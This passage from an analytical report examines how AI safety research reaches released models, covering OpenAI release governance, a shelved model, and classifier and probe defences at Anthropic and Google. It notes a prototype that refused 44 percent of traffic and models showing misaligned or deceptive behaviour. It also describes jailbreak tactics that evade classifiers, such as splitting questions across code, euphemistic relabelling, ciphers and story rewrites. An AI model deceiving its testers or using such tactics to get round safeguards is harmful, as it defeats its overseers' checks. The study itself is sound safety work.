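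These assignments show that the boundary between safety research and model training is fairly open at both companies. They do not show how many of the researchers' methods reach a released model. They also do not show whether a safety researcher can stop a release, because working with a training team every day does not necessarily give an engineer a vote on whether the model is ready.

### Supplying the method and judging the model

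Most liaisons in the older studies aimed only to get a product group to use something. If a factory adopted a new coating that later peeled, that was embarrassing, but nobody had asked the liaison to certify the coating or stop the production line. AI safety staff often give the model-building team a method for making the model safer and then help decide whether the resulting model is safe enough.

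The two jobs conflict. A researcher might spend four months on a training method to reduce deception, which the training team adopts partly as a favor. If a test a month before release suggests that the model has only learned to deceive in ways the usual tests miss, she has to report that the method failed and the training team wasted its effort, and recommend that their shared manager delay the launch. She may do so, but she has reasons to prefer a more reassuring reading of an ambiguous test.

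Complete separation is not a good answer either, because an outsider may not know what to test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how a model designed for long tasks failed in ways that the existing evaluations had not captured when the company's own staff began using it. The company paused access, built new evaluations from those failures and added monitoring before restoring limited use. A reviewer who saw only the original test results would have had little reason to object.

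A company can reduce the conflict by making different people responsible for building the safety method, testing the model and deciding whether to release it. OpenAI partly did so. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects its advice, and a board committee oversees those decisions. Obsolete reported that by 2025 OpenAI had put all its safety governance under this group, and that the head of Preparedness had stepped down to do hands-on work on healthcare.

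The Safety Advisory Group consists of OpenAI leaders, so it can be independent of a particular training team but not of the company. Its advice can be expensive, because OpenAI's rules require enough safeguards before deployment if a model reaches the "High" risk threshold, and during development as well if it reaches "Critical". A company that rates its own models therefore has a financial reason to prefer the lower rating, even if everyone involved is honest.

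The Hugging Face attack led to such a disagreement. OpenAI had been treating GPT-5.6 as a High cybersecurity risk. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2026) that if the attack did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much better how the threshold worked. Another interpretation was that Critical required a more severe kind of vulnerability. Because reasonable people could disagree about the definition, there is good reason to want someone outside the company to apply it.

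In August, OpenAI introduced a rule that relies less on anyone's willingness to object. Automated monitors alert the safety, security and research teams to worrying behavior during training or evaluation. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the run immediately (Fortune, 2026). A junior safety researcher would therefore not have to convince a senior manager that the danger is real. However, people in a hurry may be too quick to call an alert false. Recording those decisions and later checking a sample of them would help.

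A company can also combine closeness with independence by placing outsiders inside it. In September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. These evaluators would see problems early but would not depend on OpenAI for promotion. Busy staff might still dismiss them, as happened to some of the British knowledge-transfer associates.

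OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in the following weeks. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they urged the company to keep its promise about embedded auditors. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The three deny leaking information to the press and say they stayed within their job mandates when dealing with outsiders. They worry that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak.

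The letter gives the account of people contesting their own dismissal, so it cannot establish whether OpenAI acted fairly. Their concern holds either way, because if the remaining staff cannot tell which conversations with outside evaluators are acceptable, the cautious ones will have fewer of them. A safety researcher who links colleagues inside the company to experts outside it is a boundary spanner, and unclear rules can cut the outside link without changing the researcher's position in the company.

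### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision about one model tested whether closeness gives safety teams influence and whether it reduces their independence. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. According to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, the model was meant to do more complex tasks without human help. In late September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (quoted in Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

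OpenAI gave up a major launch only weeks before it was due. The Milwaukee Sun reported that the company's own tests had found that the model fell short of its safety and alignment standards. Under the new structure, Jain reported to the executive in charge of research, so the decision is good evidence that a safety organization merged with research can still influence a release. If working closely with researchers had made the safety staff powerless or unwilling to object, OpenAI would probably have released the model.

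OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in the same week that Chen announced the merger, although the company itself reported that the model showed concerning forms of misaligned behavior compared with earlier models. Less than three months later, it stopped a model because of its alignment results. One could read this rough before-and-after comparison as showing the effect of giving safety staff a more direct role.

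But with one model released and another shelved, nobody can separate the merger's effect from the effects of other changes in between. The Hugging Face attack had made another failure far more damaging, OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Fortune reported in August that the company had paused AI training for two weeks and tightened its security procedures. GPT-6.1 Astra may also have behaved worse than GPT-5.6.

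The decision is even weaker evidence of independence. Suppose safety staff review ten models, of which two are plainly unsafe and three are less obviously so. Independent reviewers stop all five, while reviewers under pressure from the release schedule stop only the two plainly unsafe ones. An outsider who sees the company stop a plainly unsafe model therefore cannot tell which kind of reviewers it has. Decisions on the three less obvious models would show the difference, but outsiders are least likely to hear about those.

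Safety and commercial interests may also have coincided in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra. A poorly aligned model may deceive its users or do things they have not authorized, and customers do not want that either. A harder test would be a model that customers would love but safety staff consider dangerous, for example because it is very good at finding flaws in software. Stopping that model would cost the company sales and prevent few complaints.

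The decision came late, which is mildly disappointing for anyone who expected the merger to involve safety staff earlier. Ideally, safety staff would find such problems before the company chose a release month. But the merger was less than three months old and may have come too late to affect much of the model's training.

Before the dismissals, Wang co-led a program at OpenAI on safety cases, according to Korbak and colleagues. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It could reduce the conflict between the two jobs, because a safety researcher who helped train the model can write it and someone with no stake in the method can check it for flaws.

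One shelved model is weak evidence. It would be more useful to know how many models failed OpenAI's internal tests, how often the Safety Advisory Group advised against a release, and how often the leadership released the model anyway. If the leadership never overruled the group, the group may have had real authority, or its members may have learned to advise only what the leadership would accept. Interviews with the people who wrote the safety cases could help to show which, if the interviewees felt free to answer.

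## How safety methods reached released AI models, 2017–2026

AI developers publish more about their safety methods than about their release decisions. For some methods, papers and staff credits show who did the work and roughly when the method was first used in a released model. Five methods are documented well enough to trace from research to use or rejection. Developers used four of them in released models, and Google DeepMind largely stopped working on the fifth after testing it.

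### Learning from human feedback

The oldest of these methods began as a way to train AI systems to pursue goals that were hard to write down. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short video clips, for example of a simulated robot, and asked which behavior was better. They trained a second model to predict these choices and used its predictions as the training reward.

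Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the idea to OpenAI's language models. People ranked a model's answers, and the researchers used the rankings to train it further. Evaluators preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The new models were also more truthful and less toxic, and scored only slightly lower on standard language tests.

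OpenAI made these models the default for its developer customers in January 2022, about four and a half years after the first paper. OpenAI did not sell access to a language model until 2020, so for three years it had no product group that could have adopted the method. After that the method had an obvious commercial use, because customers wanted a model that followed instructions. Poor communication between groups therefore probably explains little of the delay.

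Christiano and Leike co-wrote both papers, and Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI between them. The method therefore reached the product along with two of its inventors, as Allen would have advised. But anyone could read the 2017 paper, so this overlap does not show that OpenAI needed them to use the method.

### Deliberative alignment at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach a model safety rules directly, whereas a model trained on human rankings has to infer them from examples. Researchers start with a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, that has so far been trained only to be helpful. They give it risky requests together with the relevant part of OpenAI's safety policy, and collect answers whose reasoning refers to that policy. A second model, also given the policy, filters out poor answers. The researchers then delete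 the policy from the prompts and train the first model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the rules without seeing them. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to reward reasoning that leads to acceptable answers.

In OpenAI's example, a user asked how to take payments the police could not trace, and disguised the request with a simple letter-substitution code. The model decoded the message, recalled the rule against helping people break the law, and refused.

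OpenAI used the method in its o-series models, beginning with o1. The *o1 system card* (2024), a safety report dated December 5, credits the model's reasoning with better enforcement of the company's policies. OpenAI published the method 15 days later. Because the method was in use before its first paper appeared, publication is a poor starting point for measuring how quickly a method transfers.

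The paper has 15 authors. OpenAI's staff credits for o1 list six of them under both reasoning research and safety, three only under reasoning research, and six only under safety. Two of the six with both credits, Mia Glaese and Saachi Jain, later ran OpenAI's merged safety organization.

The credits may exaggerate the overlap, since a safety researcher could earn a research credit just for training o1 to refuse harmful requests. But the three authors without a safety credit, Hongyu Ren, Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung, were all "foundational contributors" to o1, so the paper did involve people central to building the model.

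The method was attractive partly because it needed no human-written answers or reasoning, which are slow and expensive to collect. OpenAI also reported that o1 was better than the earlier GPT-4o at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones, which a product group has its own reasons to want. But o1 was also better at reasoning in general, so this comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from the safety training.

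### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team built a separate model, called a classifier, to monitor the conversation and stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that get a model to answer most of the forbidden questions on a subject. The team first writes a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model then generates thousands of examples of each kind, and the team trains the classifier on them (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*).

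An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking the prototype, and none got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But it also refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable. The team then added many more examples of harmless content, adjusted the thresholds and used a smaller model as the classifier. The revised version, which covered chemical weapons, blocked 95 percent of test attacks, compared with 14 percent for the model's own training. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 percent.

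Refusals fell partly because the rules covered fewer subjects than the prototype's. When the team applied the improved method to the prototype's rules, which also covered biological, nuclear and radiological weapons, it refused about 1.74 percent of traffic.

Anthropic announced the method on February 3, 2025, and used it in a released model, Claude Opus 4, that May. The first deployed classifiers covered only biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company could not rule out that Opus 4 was capable enough to need the stronger safeguards that its Responsible Scaling Policy requires for more dangerous models. Sharma and colleagues had done their research as part of the company's commitments under that policy.

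Anthropic's policy created what Gruber and Marquis called demand for the classifiers, because the company had promised to have such protections before releasing a sufficiently dangerous model. The people who wanted to release that model therefore had a reason to accept a safeguard that delayed its launch and made it more expensive to run. Few research groups in the older studies had that advantage.

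The contribution statement in the first paper also shows that engineers joined early. Raj Agarwal, Rob Gilson and Alex Silverstein built the version that checks an answer as the model writes it, and two researchers put the classifiers on Anthropic's developer interface for outsiders to attack. This happened months before Opus 4 came out, so it is the clearest case here of joint work before adoption.

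### Making the classifiers cheap

Sharma and colleagues called their improved system practical to deploy. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported that the system's cost and refusals had limited where Anthropic could use it. Sharma also wrote most of the second paper, so largely the same team was revising its own judgment.

The team had also found new attacks. Some attackers split a forbidden question among harmless-looking pieces of computer code and asked the model to reassemble it. Others had the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings" in its answer. A classifier that sees only the question or only the answer can miss these attacks, so the researchers built one that reads both together. To save computation, they then added a less demanding first check that passes only suspicious conversations to the main classifier.

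In the final version, the first check is an activation probe, a very small classifier that reads activations, the numbers a language model computes internally while it processes text. The model computes these anyway, so reading them takes almost no extra computation.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of question and answer | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
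| One classifier for both | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first | 28 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe first | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the classifiers add about 1 percent to the compute used by Claude Opus 4, and that refusals fell by 87 percent, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent of harmless queries. The reduction in added compute is impressive. But the older design in the table refused only 0.073 percent of traffic, so most of the drop in refusals did not come from the new design.

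The gain in security is also less certain than it looks in the table. Attackers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries against the final system, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the oldest system. If the two were equally secure, chance would produce a result at least this favorable to the final system about 15 percent of the time.

The 0.05 percent figure comes from a "shadow deployment" on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. The term usually means that a system evaluates real conversations without acting on them, so this deployment is weaker evidence of use than the release of Opus 4.

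The second paper names 14 people who worked on infrastructure, including Agarwal, Gilson and Silverstein. Hoagy Cunningham led the probe research, Andrew Persic led the probe infrastructure, and Jordan Abderrachid contributed significantly to both. As at OpenAI, part of the link between research and production was a person who did both jobs.

Classifiers can also help a company release a model sooner. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with a deliberately broad biology classifier, planning to refine it later because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed general access. When a classifier blocks Fable 5's answer, an older model, Opus 4.8, can answer instead. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early finding that more than 95 percent of sessions involved no such switch,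 but adds that the cybersecurity and biology classifiers seemed quite sensitive. Anthropic kept the same biological safeguards for Fable 5.1.

### Why Google DeepMind cut back on sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, had hoped to use activations differently. An activation is a long list of numbers in which many concepts overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite that list as a combination of a few "features", each ideally a concept a person can recognize, such as a request for a weapon.

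According to an early progress update from Google DeepMind, scaling these autoencoders to larger models was at one point one of the team's two main goals. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues had developed a better way to train them, described in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*.

The team then tried a practical task, detecting harmful intent in user prompts that differed from those used in training. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which learn how much weight to give each number in the activation. Linear probes also needed little computation. Because of this result and related work, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

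Other researchers reported similar problems. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could match several results that had at first looked promising. Two of them wrote in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that their conclusions had become "substantially more negative" since a post a few months earlier. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew, and the autoencoders recovered only 9 percent of those features.

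Sparse autoencoders may still be useful for exploring what a model has learned, and Kantamneni and colleagues did not rule out other uses. But the team had good technical reasons to prefer another method for detecting harmful prompts, and a liaison could not have made the autoencoders more accurate.

### Probes for Gemini

The work on autoencoders left Google DeepMind with people who knew how well simple probes performed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Five of its seven authors had earlier written papers on sparse autoencoders, which had failed a practical test in which probes did better.

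Their main problem was long prompts. Users can give Gemini prompts of up to about a million tokens (words or pieces of words), and a common kind of probe averages its score over the whole prompt. One harmful sentence among many pages of harmless code barely changes that average. The probe the researchers chose instead scores stretches of ten tokens and uses the highest score.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Disguised attacks missed | Overall error |
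|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 14.2% | 8.6% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% | 2.0% |

The overall error also covers several other tests. It weights a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and Google wants to avoid blocking legitimate users. With different weights, the running average might have looked much better.

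The selected probe nearly matched Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When the probe handled the clear cases and passed uncertain ones to Flash, the two together made fewer errors than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error are wide. Training a probe directly on long prompts was 22 times as expensive and lowered the error only slightly.

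These results explain why Google would use a probe, but the probe missed more than 40 percent of attacks that another model had rewritten as part of a story. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defense.

By January 2026, Google had put probes into public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues write that their findings "informed" this deployment, but they don't specify which design Google chose. They thank 15 people from Gemini Introspection, a separate workstream they collaborated with, for adding probes to the product. None of the 15 co-wrote the paper. Arthur Conmy proposed the research project, but the paper names nobody as the contact between the two groups.

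Google's case therefore looks more like a transfer between groups than OpenAI's does. It also resembles the joint projects at IBM and Bell Labs.

### Is safety work a local task?

In Allen, Katz and Tushman's terms, safety work seems to include both universal and local tasks, and the same people often do both.

The basic ideas spread easily. Less than four months after OpenAI published deliberative alignment, an outside group used the idea in *STAR-1* (2025). The group wrote its own policies for eight categories of harm, drawing on rules published by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, and used a Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate the reasoning. It apparently needed only a public description of the method, without a researcher from OpenAI. But as a research project, *STAR-1* did not have to meet a product's limits on cost or refusals.

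Anthropic and Google also arrived at similar designs in the same month, in which a probe that needs little compute refers doubtful cases to a larger model. Google's researchers had read Anthropic's earlier work on probes and built on it. Like the good research teams in Katz and Tushman's laboratory, they followed outside work themselves instead of relying on a gatekeeper.

Making such an idea work in a product took more local knowledge. Google's comparison included a running-average probe, a design that Anthropic researchers had proposed for long texts. It caught nearly all the long attacks but flagged more than one in eight harmless long prompts. This may be partly because Google tested it on prompts of about a million tokens, many times longer than most conversations.

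A probe also reads the activations of one particular model, so a company normally has to train a new probe for each model. The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on who uses the product and how much a refusal annoys them. A safety researcher who never sees the product's traffic could easily build something like Anthropic's prototype, which stopped attackers but also stopped 44 percent of other users. This is a good argument for working closely with the product group once a method has shown promise, but a weaker one for embedding researchers who are still looking for the basic idea.

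### Users and spreaders

These safety methods mostly avoided the trouble that Nochur and Allen's appointees had in winning over colleagues. One team can install a classifier that protects every conversation with a model, without having to persuade other engineers to learn it. Deliberative alignment is similar, since training a model once affects all its users.

After a safety method is used in one model, each new model team still has to adopt it and accept its drawbacks. Anthropic carried its method from Opus 4 to later models, and OpenAI carried its own from o1 to o3, but that doesn't show whether new people learned the method or the original team did the work again.

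The best available clue is the growing number of people on Anthropic's project. For the first paper, three engineers built the output classifiers with support from two others. For the second, those three were among 14 people working on infrastructure. They may have taught the others, or Anthropic may have assigned more staff because it had already decided to use the method widely. The two papers also divide the work differently, so the numbers are not exactly comparable.

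Joint work appeared in all three recent adoptions, while the published accounts of sparse autoencoders mention no product engineers. This fits the older advice to involve the receiving group early, but the selection effect could produce the same pattern if companies assign product engineers to methods they already plan to use. Anthropic had promised safeguards before its engineers joined the classifier project. Once sparse autoencoders had performed worse than a simpler method, nobody had a reason to assign product engineers to them. OpenAI and Google published only after using their methods, so their author lists do not show whether product staff joined before or after the decision to adopt.

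None of the contribution statements lists an appointed liaison, but such statements are a poor way to find one because they credit people for code, experiments and writing. A manager who spent two months persuading a release team to accept 23.7 percent more computation might be listed under "management support", the heading used for Nikhil Saxena and Mu Lin in Anthropic's second paper, or not at all. An informal gatekeeper would be even harder to identify.

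### Selective publication and shared code

These methods are well documented largely because companies used them and wanted to explain them, so four adoptions out of five can't be taken as an 80 percent transfer rate for AI developers. Smith and colleagues' report of a failure is unusual, and even that team had found a better alternative. A safety method that worked but that a model-building team refused to commit resources to would probably leave no public record.

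No AI developer appears to have published how many safety projects it completed in a given year and how many of those reached a released model. The short time between a method's publication and its use may also understate how long the work took. Anthropic's outside testers were already attacking classifiers in 2024, so the classifier project took longer than its announcement and release dates suggest.

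AI developers also have an advantage that the older laboratories lacked. Their researchers can experiment on the same model that the company sells, and engineers can copy a finished classifier exactly. Morris Tanenbaum's colleagues at Bell Labs could not copy the metallurgists' skill. Google had already gained a similar advantage from its hybrid approach to research. When the prototype and the product share so much, a company may have less need to move a researcher along with the technology.

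Shared code does not remove the need for contact, however. During the tests of Anthropic's prototype, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the harmful answers correctly, but a bug in the surrounding software let the model send up to 128 more tokens before it stopped. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed the bug, so someone had to understand both the classifier and the software meant to stop the model when an answer was flagged.
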